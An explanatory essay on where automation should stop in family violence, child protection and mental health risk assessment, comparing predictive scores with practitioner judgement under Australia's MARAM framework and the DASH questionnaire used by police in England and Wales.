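# Where automation should stop in high-risk social service work: family violence, child safety and mental health risk assessment

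## How risk is assessed and which parts can be automated

Risk assessment in social services means judging how likely someone is to come to serious harm, from whom and how soon, so that a service can intervene before it happens. Family violence services assess risk for people whose partners or relatives abuse them, and police do so after a call to a home. Child protection agencies assess risk when someone reports possible abuse or neglect, and mental health services do so for patients who may hurt themselves or another person. A practitioner (a social worker, specialist worker, clinician or police officer) usually makes the assessment and is accountable for it.

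Agencies first used software to store files, and later to calculate risk from them. Some now also use generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that write text) for notes and reports. "Automating risk assessment" can therefore mean anything from typing up an interview to deciding not to visit a family.

### From the phone call to the file

In a hypothetical case, a school nurse calls a child protection hotline. A seven-year-old boy has told her that his father, who moved out in the spring, came back one night and grabbed his mother by the throat. The nurse has already phoned the mother, who said it was nothing and that the father had been talking about killing himself.

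At intake, a hotline worker writes down what the nurse reports and opens a file. Software can transcribe the call and retrieve any records the agency already holds under the family's names, such as earlier reports, court orders and the father's convictions. If the software matches the father to the wrong records, the file will contain another man's history.

Triage comes next, when someone decides how fast the agency should respond, or whether it should respond at all. Child protection agencies call the second decision screening. They "screen in" the reports they will investigate and "screen out" the rest. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how a large county in the western United States does it. A hotline supervisor sends emergencies straight to a caseworker or the police and dismisses calls that allege no abuse.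 Most other reports go to a team of a facilitator and up to three caseworkers, which has an hour to review up to four reports. The team reads the caller's account, the earlier reports and any criminal history, then chooses between no action, a less formal assessment and a formal investigation. Software could score the nurse's report for such a team or recommend one of the three responses. It could also make the decision itself, by closing every report below some score before anyone had read it.

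If the agency screens the report in, a practitioner interviews the mother and the boy. Software can prompt the questions, transcribe the answers and summarise them, but what the mother says may depend on who is asking. She told the nurse it was nothing, and she may give a different answer to a worker she trusts. A summary that keeps "argument at the flat" but omits the hand on the throat would be dangerous, even if it read well.

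The practitioner then sets a risk level and draws up a safety plan with the mother. The plan might include new locks, a protection order, a place in a refuge, or a call to the mental health crisis team about the father. A tool could calculate the risk level, and a program could recommend safety measures, but whether those measures would make her safer depends on what she is willing to do and how he is likely to react when he finds out.

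Risk changes, so workers review the case some weeks later. In the meantime, software can check for new police call-outs and recalculate the risk score after each one. Workers also keep a record throughout, which software can draft. Other workers will rely on that record, possibly years later, and so will anyone who builds a statistical model from the agency's files.

Across these stages, software can fetch, transcribe, summarise, score, recommend or decide. All of these except deciding are decision support, because a person can still follow or reject the output. An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Human review means a person examines the output before it affects the family and has the power to change the result. The boundary between supporting a decision and making it is less firm than these definitions suggest, because a team with fifteen minutes for a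 report will base its view of the family largely on the summary and score it is given. Services that require a human assessment treat setting the risk level as non-delegable, meaning that a practitioner must do it and answer for it, whatever tools were used.

### Four ways to reach a risk level

The oldest method is unaided judgement, also called unstructured or clinical judgement. The practitioner decides which factors to consider and how much weight to give each. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* describes the approach as flexible, quick and centred on the person. Its structure varies between clinicians, and perhaps between patients of the same clinician.

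Practitioners using structured professional judgement must consider every factor on a fixed list, each linked to the harm by research, but they reach their own conclusion instead of adding up points. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* sets out the usual procedure in six steps: identify which of the listed factors are present, gather information, consider how relevant each factor is to this person, develop an explanation of the risk (a "formulation"), plan how to manage it, and communicate the judgement. Critics object that practitioners still combine the facts informally when they move from relevance to formulation. Family violence services in the Australian state of Victoria use structured professional judgement.

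An actuarial tool removes that discretion by using set weights to turn answers to fixed questions into a score. It does not explain why a factor is associated with harm. Structured Decision Making, the most common system in American child protection, is an actuarial tool that adds or subtracts points for each answer. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, many states and counties use the same weights, typically without checking them against local cases. Workers still have to use their judgement to answer some questions, such as whether the father's drinking is a problem.

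Predictive risk models go further and drop most of the questions. They compute a score from administrative or health records, using weights derived from thousands of past cases by statistical methods or machine learning. The model in the western county uses the family's history in the case management system and deliberately excludes the current report. A caller's exaggeration or a screener's mistake therefore cannot affect the score, but the invented family would also have received the same score whatever the nurse had said. By law, screeners must decide whether the present allegation amounts to harm or imminent risk, which is not quite what the score measures, as Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge.

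### The case for the formula

The strongest general argument for automating the risk level predates the software. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He counted how many of 21 facts about each man were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they were undecided about a sizeable share of the men.

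In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked more generally whether a trained clinician or a formula makes better predictions from the same facts about a person. He found about 20 studies comparing the two. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula equalled or beat the clinicians in all of them, after a correction changed the one apparent exception to a tie.

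By then William Grove had carried out a much larger meta-analysis, statistically pooling 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour, from diagnoses to bankruptcies. He counted a study as favouring the formula or the clinicians only if the gap in accuracy was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between being right 50 and 60 per cent of the time. Sixty-four studies favoured the formula, 64 were about even and 8 favoured the clinicians. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the formula used, and more. Neither experience nor years of training made much difference to how well they did.

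Grove and Meehl argue that the common reply from practitioners, that they use both methods, avoids the problem. A researcher can take ideas from anywhere, but someone deciding a single case must combine the facts either by a rule or by judgment. If the score for the nurse's report is low and the worker is alarmed, the decision can follow only one of them. Some evidence on overriding scores comes from a different field, the assessment of people convicted of sexual offences. *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism* summarises a meta-analysis of 118 studies, which found that predictions tended to get worse when clinicians adjusted an actuarial score.

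It is unclear how far this carries over to social services. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) examined the research on violence and offending and found it weaker than its reputation. None of the nine systematic reviews it located directly compared tools with unaided judgement. Of the 46 underlying studies, nearly two-thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier and 89 per cent had a high risk of bias. In 41 per cent of the studies, researchers inferred the clinician's prediction from a legal decision instead of asking for one, treating a recommendation for release as a forecast of low risk. One of the nine reviews looked for studies of unaided judgement about violence between partners and found none.

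The same group then made the missing comparison in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 31 studies that had tested both methods directly, covering 45,673 risk judgements. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgement, even after the researchers allowed for the risk of bias. Meehl therefore appears to be right about unaided judgement.

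Structured professional judgement is harder to outperform, and it is the relevant comparison where services already work from a fixed list of factors. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* (Zhu, Pan and Zhao, 2025) pooled 28 studies of child risk tools. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen child who came to harm above a randomly chosen child who did not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Structured judgement averaged 0.751, actuarial tools 0.662, and checklists built on expert consensus 0.580. A 2017 meta-analysis in the same field ranked actuarial tools first. Both analyses compared different tools on different families, so neither ranking is secure. For violence risk, *"Don't know" scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth* describes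 the two methods as about equally accurate, and says treatment services tend to prefer structured judgement because the individual factors help them plan.

Nobody has yet shown why risk assessment tools outperform unaided judgement. In their 2021 review, Viljoen and colleagues offer several untested explanations, and which one is true affects how much of the assessment should be automated. Tools may help because they make people look at the right facts. If so, a structured list gives most of the benefit, and the practitioner can still decide the risk level. If the gain comes from weighting the facts correctly, a formula should set the level.

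Better prediction also does not guarantee less violence. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* describes a review of 12 studies, covering 7,350 patients or offenders, that tested whether using risk tools reduced violence or other offending. Seven found no effect, four found a reduction and one had mixed results. A risk level can reduce violence only if someone acts on it, and Meehl's question did not cover what people do with a prediction.

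### What the accuracy figures mean

An AUC describes how well a tool ranks people. A service also has to choose a cut-off above which it will act, and it then needs to know how many people it will miss and how many it will flag for nothing. Four measures answer that:

- The base rate is how common the harm is in the group under assessment.
- Sensitivity is the share of people who come to harm whom the tool had flagged.
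- Specificity is the share of people who do not come to harm whom the tool had left unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do come to harm.

In an example with invented numbers, a service assesses 10,000 people, of whom 1 per cent will come to serious harm within a year. Its tool has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent.

| | Will come to harm | Will not | Total |
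|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The tool misses 20 people and wrongly flags 990. The positive predictive value follows from the other three measures:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The positive predictive value here is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.099), or about 7.5 per cent, so more than nine in ten flags are false alarms. This is because the base rate is low. A small error rate among the 9,900 people who would not come to harm produces far more flags than a high success rate among the 100 who would. If the same tool assessed a group in which 10 per cent would come to harm, its positive predictive value would be about 47 per cent. At a base rate of 1 per cent, specificity would have to rise above 99 per cent for half the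 flags to be right.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide in such a setting. This tool classifies 89.9 per cent of the 10,000 people correctly. A rule that flagged nobody would classify 99 per cent correctly but miss every true case.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. If the service lowers it so that sensitivity rises to 90 per cent and specificity falls to 80 per cent, it finds ten more of the people in danger but wrongly flags another 990 people.

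A tool with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. In the first version, flagged people are over seven times as likely to come to harm as people in the service's caseload generally. That may be ample reason for a phone call, but it would not justify taking a child away.

### What each error costs

A missed case can end in a death. *Detection of unsafety in families with parental and/or child developmental problems*, a Dutch study, cites an estimate that up to about 50 children die from abuse or neglect in the Netherlands each year. Child welfare workers had some involvement in a considerable number of those cases. Such deaths are public, and the agency gets the blame. Haim and Vaithianathan point out that this gives agencies a reason to investigate too much.

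Most false alarms go unseen. An investigation is a burden and often a stigma even if it finds nothing. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, an investigation that upholds the allegation usually puts the accused person on a state register, which can bar them from certain jobs. Later consequences can include foster care and, in extreme cases, the permanent loss of parental rights. In mental health and criminal justice, a mistaken judgement of high risk can contribute to detention or involuntary admission to hospital.

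A false alarm can also discourage a victim-survivor (the adult or child who experiences the violence) from seeking help again. If a mother asks for help with a violent partner and the agency then considers whether she can keep her son, she has a reason not to ask again. The next assault may go unrecorded, and in the agency's data her family would look like one in which the violence had stopped.

Choosing a cut-off means deciding how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one person at risk. The first version of the invented tool raises about twelve false alarms for each person it correctly flags. No amount of data can show whether twelve is too many, because that depends on what the service does to the people it flags and how much harm it thinks it can prevent.

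### Records of what services did

The figures in the invented example depend on knowing who came to harm, which real services seldom do. The Dutch study quotes two estimates of child maltreatment in the Netherlands, 34 victims a year per 1,000 children based on official reports and 99 per 1,000 based on self-reports. Neither can simply be taken as the true rate. *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment* found low agreement between measures taken during childhood and what people recalled later, but cautions against concluding that the recollections are wrong.

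Model builders therefore use a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for the harm. The western county's model predicts whether the child will be removed from home within 24 months. Removal is serious and its date is reliably recorded, but it is a decision made by an agency and a court, so a child who suffers at home unnoticed counts as a good outcome. If workers have been quicker to remove children from poor families, a model trained on their decisions will learn the same pattern. Further reports to the hotline are no better a measure, because they depend on who is watching the family and how readily they call.

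Some outcomes are missing from the data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) used 83,311 reports to the child maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Whether the child went into care within two years was known only for reports that call workers had screened in, a problem statisticians call selective labels. False negatives are most likely to be among the screened-out reports.

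The other difficulty is that services try to prevent the harm they predict, and the more they succeed, the less accurate their predictions appear. If the practitioner in the nurse's case sets the risk at high, and the mother and boy move to a refuge where the father cannot find them, the file will show a high rating and no harm, which will look like a false alarm. In the invented example, suppose the service acts on every flag and so prevents 60 of the 80 harms that the tool correctly predicted. The records now contain 40 people who came to harm, 20 flagged and 20 missed. Measured sensitivity has dropped from 80 to 50 per cent and positive predictive value from 7.5 to under 2 per cent, although the tool has not changed.

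Using a proxy such as child removal can cause distortion in the opposite direction. A high score prompts an investigation, which can lead to the child's removal, and the removal then seems to confirm the score.

The long-running comparison between clinicians and formulas has the same flaw. In most of the studies that Viljoen and colleagues reviewed in 2021, professionals made the unaided judgements as part of their work and may have acted to prevent the harm they predicted. Researchers made all the structured ratings, and used them only for research.

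*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) traces the problem to the fact that people can observe only the outcome of the decision they actually made. One remedy is to estimate the outcome under the other decision. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) did this with child welfare data, comparing an ordinary model of recorded outcomes with a model of what would happen if nobody investigated. The second model agreed better with social workers' assessments of risk and was more useful for predicting which of the investigated children would be placed outside the home. Those checks were indirect, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same child without the investigation. This kind of estimate also assumes that the data contain workers' reasons for stepping in. In the invented case, the reason was something a boy told a school nurse, which would be missing from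 a model built on the family's past records.

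## Practitioner-led family violence assessment in Australia

Suppose the nurse in the invented case works in Melbourne, and child protection refers the mother to a specialist family violence service. The worker there follows the Victorian Government's *Family Violence Multi-Agency Risk Assessment and Management Framework* (MARAM), which covers a case from the first suspicion of violence through to recovery. Safe and Equal, the state's peak body for specialist family violence services, says on its web page *Multi-Agency Risk Assessment and Management (MARAM) Framework* that MARAM applies to more than 6,000 organisations. MARAM is the most fully developed version of practitioner-led assessment in Australia, and the Department of Social Services' *National Family and Domestic Violence Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) adapts its model for the whole country.

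MARAM divides the work by expertise. Workers in general services learn to recognise violence and refer people on, and some also carry out a shorter "intermediate" assessment. *Responsibility 7*, the Victorian Government's practice guide for the "comprehensive" assessment, restricts that assessment to specialists who spend all or most of their time on family violence. They use structured professional judgement, working through a long list of questions before setting the level of risk and recording their reasons.

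### What goes into the judgement

Under an earlier Victorian framework, practitioners used professional judgement to combine the victim-survivor's own view of her danger with a list of risk factors. MARAM added information from other services and an "intersectional" analysis, as the Victorian Government's *Key concepts for practice* explains.

The practitioner asks the victim-survivor how frightened she is, whether she thinks the violence will continue and whether it is getting worse. If she rates the risk to herself or a child as high, the practitioner must set the level at "serious", even if the practitioner has found no other risk factor. A low rating does not determine the level. Victim-survivors may play down the danger because they have grown used to it, do not yet trust the worker, or fear that child protection will take their children. If the risk factors suggest a higher risk than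 she reports, the practitioner asks how she reached her view, tells her what research has found about those factors, and returns to the question at the end.

Both governments cite evidence for giving her view so much weight. The Victorian Government calls it the most accurate assessment of her risk. The Department of Social Services is more cautious, calling fear of serious harm one of the strongest short-term indicators of a severe outcome but warning that victim-survivors sometimes underestimate the danger. MARAM's one-way rule fits the department's description, since practitioners accept her view when she says she is in danger but question it when she says she is safe. However, a woman who says she is very afraid may lose some control over who hears about it. Victoria treats a finding of serious risk as akin to a "serious threat" under its privacy laws, which allows services to share information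 without consent.

The practitioner then covers the evidence-based risk factors by asking about particular behaviour, such as threats to kill, stalking or choking. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "not known". A "yes" can come from the woman, from signs the practitioner has noticed or from another service, and the practitioner notes the source. Some items are "high-risk factors", which research links to death or serious injury. For each factor present, the practitioner considers how severe the harm could be, how likely it is and how soon it might happen. A change in behaviour usually matters more than a steady frequency. Infrequent violence can still be serious if the perpetrator is now threatening to repeat it.

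Someone has to ask directly about strangulation because, according to the national framework, only about half of survivors have visible injuries, even in severe cases. The framework also reports that actual or intended separation featured in 58 per cent of killings of women by male partners in Australia between 2010 and 2018. That figure covers only women who were killed, so it does not mean that a woman who leaves has anything like a 58 per cent chance of being killed. The Department of Social Services cautions that no single factor can predict homicide.

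Information from other services fills gaps in a victim's account, especially about the perpetrator's past. Victoria amended its Family Violence Protection Act 2008 to authorise this sharing. Staff from the courts, police, corrections and the state's families department search their own databases, and the Central Information Point combines the results into one report on the perpetrator. The national framework gives an example of what can happen when information isn't shared. Raj, a prison officer, hears a prisoner say he will hunt down his former wife when he gets out. Raj is unsure what privacy law allows and tells nobody, so she is in danger when the man leaves prison.

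Intersectional analysis is the hardest element to define. It considers how gender, race, disability, visa status and other parts of a person's situation combine to produce disadvantage. In practice, the worker asks how the perpetrator exploits that situation and what might stop the woman from getting help. The Department of Social Services says that being Aboriginal, disabled or a migrant is not in itself a risk factor. A statistical model does not make that distinction. If its data show more harm to women on temporary visas, visa status can raise the score, whether the cause is a partner's threats of deportation or something else. However, it is much easier to check how a model has used visa status than whether a practitioner has thought about it well.

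The practitioner then weighs all this against descriptions of each level:

| Level | Risk factors | Victim-survivor's own view |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | Some factors, but no high-risk ones; safety measures are in place | Low fear, high safety |
| Elevated risk | Several factors, including some high-risk ones; a serious outcome is not likely | Elevated fear, medium safety |
| Serious risk | Several high-risk factors, possibly escalating; a further serious outcome is likely and may be imminent | High or extreme fear, low safety |
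| Serious risk requiring immediate protection | As for serious risk, but earlier safety measures have failed and the violence has escalated or probably will | High or extreme fear, extremely low safety |

### How the mother's answers change

The worker sees the mother alone and explains why she is asking, who might see the answers, and that the mother can skip any question. The mother says that her husband pushed her once, that it is over now that he has moved out, and that she is not really afraid. She confirms that he has talked about killing himself. When the worker asks whether he has ever choked her, the mother says she doesn't remember, and the worker records the answer as "not known".

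So far, the sheet shows a recent separation, suicide threats, one push and a low level of fear. A report from the Central Information Point shows that a previous partner took out an intervention order (a court order to protect her) against him six years ago, and that he breached it twice.

The mother came to Australia on a partner visa. The worker knows that some men use a visa as a threat, so she asks whether he has ever mentioned it. He has told the mother that if she spoke to the police, she would be sent home and her son would stay with him. Child protection is already involved, so the worker does not promise that it will stay away. She explains what it is likely to do, says she can see how carefully the mother looks after the boy, and offers to arrange legal advice about the visa.

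The mother then says he held her by the throat until she could not speak, and that it was the second time. When the worker asks what she does to stay safe, she says she sleeps in her son's room with a chest of drawers against the door. The worker tells her what researchers have found about strangulation and separation and asks again how afraid she is, and this time she says she is very afraid.

The worker sets the level at serious. Her written reasons are the repeated strangulation, the separation, the suicide threats, the breached order and the mother's fear. She does not choose the highest level because it requires safety measures to have failed, and nobody has tried any yet. She assesses the boy separately, since his danger may differ from his mother's, and she and the mother start on a plan for that night.

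The difficult part of this assessment was getting the mother's final answers. A spreadsheet could apply MARAM's rule for a woman who rates herself at high risk, and an actuarial tool would probably have given a high score too if someone had entered those answers. With her first answers, the tool might well have put her in a low band.

### The national framework and its silence on AI

Australia's federal, state and territory leaders agreed in September 2024 to develop a common approach to family violence risk. The Department of Social Services published it in August 2026, after ministers from every jurisdiction endorsed it. It is addressed to governments, which must align their own frameworks with it but can decide how.

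The national framework describes structured professional judgement as widely recognised best practice. Checklists, prompts and decision templates may support this judgement, but the department writes that they are meant to "inform, not replace" it. According to a footnote, though, the people assessing risk in many places are not family violence specialists, and they may rely more on tools because they lack the knowledge or experience to apply structured judgement consistently. This is a large exception. By the department's figures, only 13 per cent of the workforce that may respond to family violence identify as specialists, and the only professional a woman sees may be her doctor.

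Some tools that the department presents as good practice also do more than prompt workers. In the Northern Territory, workers complete a common form covering risk factors, professional judgement and the victim-survivor's own view. The completed form provides a risk level and recommended actions.

Technology appears in the national framework mainly as a way to share information between agencies. Western Australia, for example, is building a central store that will combine government records on victim-survivors and perpetrators in near real time. The framework mentions AI only as a source of fake intimate images that perpetrators use for abuse. It does not cover predictive risk models or the use of generative AI in assessments and case notes, although the Victorian privacy regulator had already investigated a child protection worker's use of ChatGPT.

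The Department of Social Services' *National Family and Domestic Violence Risk Assessment Framework Consultation Summary Report* also does not mention AI. It summarises the department's consultation with peak bodies, specialist services and groups representing victim-survivors between August and November 2025. Because the summary is the department's own synthesis, the omission may reflect what the department asked or chose to include. Participants did say clearly that comprehensive risk assessment should remain with specialist services, but they were distinguishing specialists from other workers and had not been asked to compare a specialist with a model.

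The national framework therefore has no rule against a state introducing a risk score. The state could call the score a tool that informs judgement, as almost every agency does with its own. The case for making the assessment non-delegable has to rest on the reasons for having practitioners lead it, and some of those reasons are stronger than others.

### What she will say, and to whom

Much of the relevant information is not in any file until a victim-survivor decides to tell someone. Participants in the consultation reported that long questionnaires can leave First Nations women feeling "mined for data". They wanted workers to explain why they were asking the questions and how the answers would help. The Victorian guide also warns that a woman may report little fear until she trusts the worker.

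But some people might prefer to disclose violence to a chatbot, which is available at any hour, does not look shocked and has no personal ties in a small town. Human listeners also make mistakes. Participants in the consultation described how a GP might let a same-sex partner stay in the room during an appointment, having never considered that she could be the abuser. However, perpetrators use spyware and read their partners' messages, so they may see what a partner types into a phone. Experiments are needed to test whether people disclose more to a chatbot or to a human, and the answer could differ between a first disclosure and a full assessment.

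Even if only a person can gain the trust needed to get the mother's account, a formula could still weigh it. Meehl's argument was about how to combine facts, and practitioners could collect the facts for a formula just as they do for their own judgement. The need for trust is therefore a strong reason for a practitioner to conduct the interview, but a weaker reason for the practitioner to set the risk level. Even with more accurate tools, a practitioner would still need to conduct the interview unless the tools could work without the mother's account, and in the invented case no record contained the second strangulation.

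The interview is also the first step in keeping her safe. In the example, the mother's view of her danger changed as she talked, and the worker learned from the chest of drawers against the door how frightened she was and what a safety plan could build on. The Department of Social Services gives a case study of a Melbourne GP, Sam, whose patient Carly comes in for a repeat prescription and keeps looking at her watch. Her boyfriend is due back in 15 minutes and gets angry if she is late. Sam asks about this and learns that the boyfriend controls her money and her contact with her family, and wants her to stop taking the pill. Carly feels safe to go home that day, and she and Sam plan how she can return to discuss contraception that is easier to hide.

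A worker can use a risk score and still talk with the woman, and might have more time to do so if software wrote the notes. Scores become dangerous when a service uses them to decide who gets a conversation at all. If the service closes a case because of a low score, the woman loses the help that a conversation might have given her and the chance to correct the score. With more accurate scores, the service would wrongly turn away fewer women, but even a perfectly accurate score would not provide a safety plan.

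### Risk that changes overnight

Practitioners often object that a score reflects risk at only one point in time. A man's behaviour can change when his partner leaves him, a court hearing approaches or he comes out of prison. MARAM therefore requires workers to review the assessment every time they have contact with the victim-survivor.

The weakest reason for keeping the assessment with people is that a score reflects risk at only one point in time. A practitioner's judgement has the same limit, and a practitioner with a full caseload may not reassess for weeks. Software can recalculate a score within minutes of a new arrest. If Western Australia's data store works as planned, a program could monitor every open case for a prison release or a breached order, which no worker has time to do.

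Continuous monitoring could not detect a change that nobody has recorded. If a mother decides to tell her husband that the marriage is over, her danger may rise that same evening, with no new entry in any database. She might tell a worker she trusts, and they could plan where she will be when he finds out. Continuous monitoring and regular contact would pick up different changes, so a service has good reason to want both. Faster and more accurate tools would further weaken the objection that automated assessment captures only a single moment.

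### False records and the wrong aggressor

Perpetrators can also influence what goes into the records. The Department of Social Services describes men who make repeated court applications, threaten to report their partners to immigration or child protection, and present themselves to police as the victim. Police may arrive to find a calm man with scratches on his face and a distressed woman who will not cooperate. If they look only at that incident, they may record her as the perpetrator, an error called misidentification. She can lose her children, her home or her job as a result.

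It is hard to say how often women who are victim-survivors are misidentified as perpetrators. According to research cited in the national framework, as many as 58 per cent of the women named as perpetrators on domestic violence orders were actually the victim-survivors, but that is an upper figure for certain places, not a national rate. The framework also reports that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander women are disproportionately affected, and that police or other agencies had recorded some Aboriginal women as both victims and perpetrators before the women were killed.

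A model that learns from these records would treat the misidentified woman as a source of danger. In *Rewriting the Algorithm*, David Mandel and Ruth Reymundo Mandel of the Safe & Together Institute, which trains child welfare agencies to work with domestic abuse, object more broadly that most child protection risk tools were never designed around domestic abuse. Agencies record incidents and compliance with services, but often fail to separate what the violent parent did from what the other parent did in response. When a mother asks for help, agencies record the contact and a model may count it against her, while the father's pattern of control goes unrecorded. Mandel and Reymundo Mandel also argue that biased records lead agencies to flag marginalised families who are not at higher risk.

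The essay proposes that workers instead document patterns of behaviour. They would ask what the violent parent has done, how it has harmed the children and the other parent, how that parent has protected the children, and how agencies have responded. This is the institute's own model, and the essay promotes it. The essay gives no figures comparing the model's accuracy with that of a score. It also asserts, but does not show, that the flagged families are at no higher risk. Poverty could increase both the danger to a child and the chance that someone reports it.

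Their method is closer to statistical prediction than they suggest. They reason that the better workers understand a man's past behaviour, the better they can anticipate what he will do, and statistical models rely on the same premise. If agencies recorded behaviour as the institute recommends, they would have much better data for training a model. The criticism of existing records is convincing, but it does not show that a practitioner must set the risk level.

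Misidentification is also difficult to use as an argument for human judgement, because people made the original mistake. Police officers, whose accuracy in domestic abuse cases is itself a problem, recorded the wrong person as the aggressor. Information sharing can then spread the error to every service that requests the file, and a specialist who reads the file may believe it. Software might even help, for example by alerting a worker that a woman newly recorded as the aggressor had called the police for help nine times before.

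A practitioner can ask the woman what happened before the police arrived, which a score based on records cannot do. Victoria gives specialists separate guidance and a tool for identifying the "predominant aggressor", the person mainly responsible for the pattern of violence and control. A more accurate model would weaken the case for leaving this judgement to people, but only if its accuracy had been tested against what really happened, because a model that agreed perfectly with the police records would repeat their mistakes.

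### Who answers, and whose answer it is

If an assessment is wrong, a person should have to explain it, because a program cannot be held accountable to the family. MARAM requires practitioners to document their reasons, so a supervisor, a court or the mother can question them about the assessment.

Accountability of this kind can exist alongside a score, because a worker can answer for relying on it and a manager for buying the tool. An actuarial tool may also be easier to explain than a judgement. Anyone can look up how many points it gave for strangulation, whereas a practitioner may not know exactly what swayed her. Accountability can also make decisions worse, because workers who fear blame may rate too many people as high risk. Even where the law requires human review, a signature may not show that anyone properly considered the rating. A practitioner can answer meaningfully for a rating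 only if she had the time, information and authority to choose a different one. This would still be true if the tool were more accurate, although she would have less reason to depart from its score.

Practitioners also disagree with one another. MARAM's levels depend on phrases such as "some" high-risk factors and "a number of" them. One worker might rate the mother at elevated risk because her husband has left, and another might rate her at serious risk for the same reason. Her rating, and the help that follows, could then depend on who was on duty. A formula always returns the same result for the same answers. This consistency is the best argument against leaving the level to individual judgement, and the national framework does little to address it. The Department of Social Services reports no figures for how often two practitioners agree or how often their ratings prove correct. Instead,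 it lists validating frameworks and tools among the things that better data could support.

The MARAM framework is demanding even for experienced services. The *MARAM quick guide* (2024) from No to Violence, a peak body for services that work with men who use violence, notes frequent concerns about the framework's complexity. Following it can take a lot of resources, particularly for small or rural organisations, and training has so far focused more on assessment than on what to do afterwards. If workers do not have time to complete the process properly, their structured judgement may in practice be closer to unaided judgement, which research has found to be less accurate than tools.

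A formula would weight answers consistently, but the answers themselves could still vary. Participants in the consultation pointed out that questions about weapons or harm to animals can stigmatise Aboriginal families who hunt. They also said that a mistranslated phrase, such as "verbal altercation", can distort an assessment. Two workers might record different answers from the same woman, and the formula would then give two scores that look equally precise. A service could reduce both problems by having the practitioner set a risk level before seeing the score. If the two were far apart, a second practitioner would review the case. This would keep a person responsible and expose some of the disagreements that now go unnoticed.

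### The claim to be heard

The remaining reason is what the service owes the victim-survivor. She has to live with the result, which may affect her home and children, and she knows things about the perpetrator that nobody else does. The second principle of the national framework makes her knowledge of her own risk central to any assessment.

Part of this claim is about accuracy. If a mother's fear is valuable because it predicts harm, a tool could use it as an input, and some forms already include a question about it. The rest of the claim does not depend on prediction. A court hears a defendant before sentencing him even if the judge could guess what he will say. Similarly, a mother may reasonably object if a service decides how much danger she is in without speaking to her. Her objection would hold even if the service were right, so more accurate tools would not resolve it.

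However, a service can listen to a victim-survivor without doing what she wants. Under MARAM, practitioners may act against her wishes for legal or safety reasons, and should explain this to her where it is safe to do so. She might also care more about whether someone changed the locks than about who set the risk level. The service must therefore give her a real chance to influence the outcome, but a practitioner does not necessarily have to be the one who weighs the information.

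Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026) summarises an article by Aislinn Conrad, a social work researcher at the University of Iowa and a former child protection investigator. The article appeared in October 2026 in the *Journal of the Society for Social Work and Research*. Conrad accepts that AI can usefully sift information to identify people at risk and help agencies decide when to step in. She wants families and survivors to have a say in how agencies use it, to know why a system flagged them and to be able to contest the decision. She also wants agencies to check a system for bias before they introduce it and regularly afterwards.

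Conrad also wants them to use it to find people housing, childcare and other services rather than to watch them more closely. As an investigator in rural Kansas, she began to wonder whether poor children were more likely to suffer abuse or just more likely to come to an agency's attention. Her concern applies to Iowa, which began working with Google in February 2026 on VISION, a child welfare information system that uses AI. Conrad warns that such a system could treat public assistance or unstable housing as a sign of danger. The same information could instead show where families need help.

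Conrad has not tested whether these recommendations make anyone safer. The right to an explanation raises a problem in family violence, because the perpetrator may want one too. Safe and Equal gives out Victoria's detailed guides to assessing perpetrators only on request, and asks services not to post them online, in case perpetrators use them to do further harm. If an agency explained a risk score fully to both parents, the father might learn which behaviour to hide and could work out what the mother had said about him. The agency would have to tell her more than it told him, and someone would first have to correctly identify the victim.

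## Police judgement and questionnaires in domestic abuse cases

Australia's national framework contains no accuracy figures for practitioners' ratings, but economists have compared the predictions of police in England and Wales with what happened over the following year. The predictions were little better than chance. Police make their assessments at the scene, often in the middle of a crisis, so the result may not apply to a specialist doing a MARAM assessment.

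### From the questions to the grade

Most forces in England and Wales have used DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour-based violence), a questionnaire that police, victim advocates and academics designed together. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes how the officer separates the couple and asks the victim 27 questions, such as whether she is injured, whether the abuse is happening more often and whether her partner has ever choked her. The officer then grades the case as standard, medium or high risk. A high grade means there are "identifiable indicators of risk of serious harm" and that the harm could happen at any time. There is no set number of "yes" answers for each grade, so DASH relies on structured professional judgement, as MARAM does.

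The grade matters because a high one should lead to a referral to a multi-agency meeting and specialist protection, while victims with lower grades get much less support. In 2014 the police inspectorate found that 10 of the 28 forces with data graded fewer than 10 per cent of cases as high risk, while three graded more than 80 per cent as high risk. The level of danger is unlikely to vary that much between police areas.

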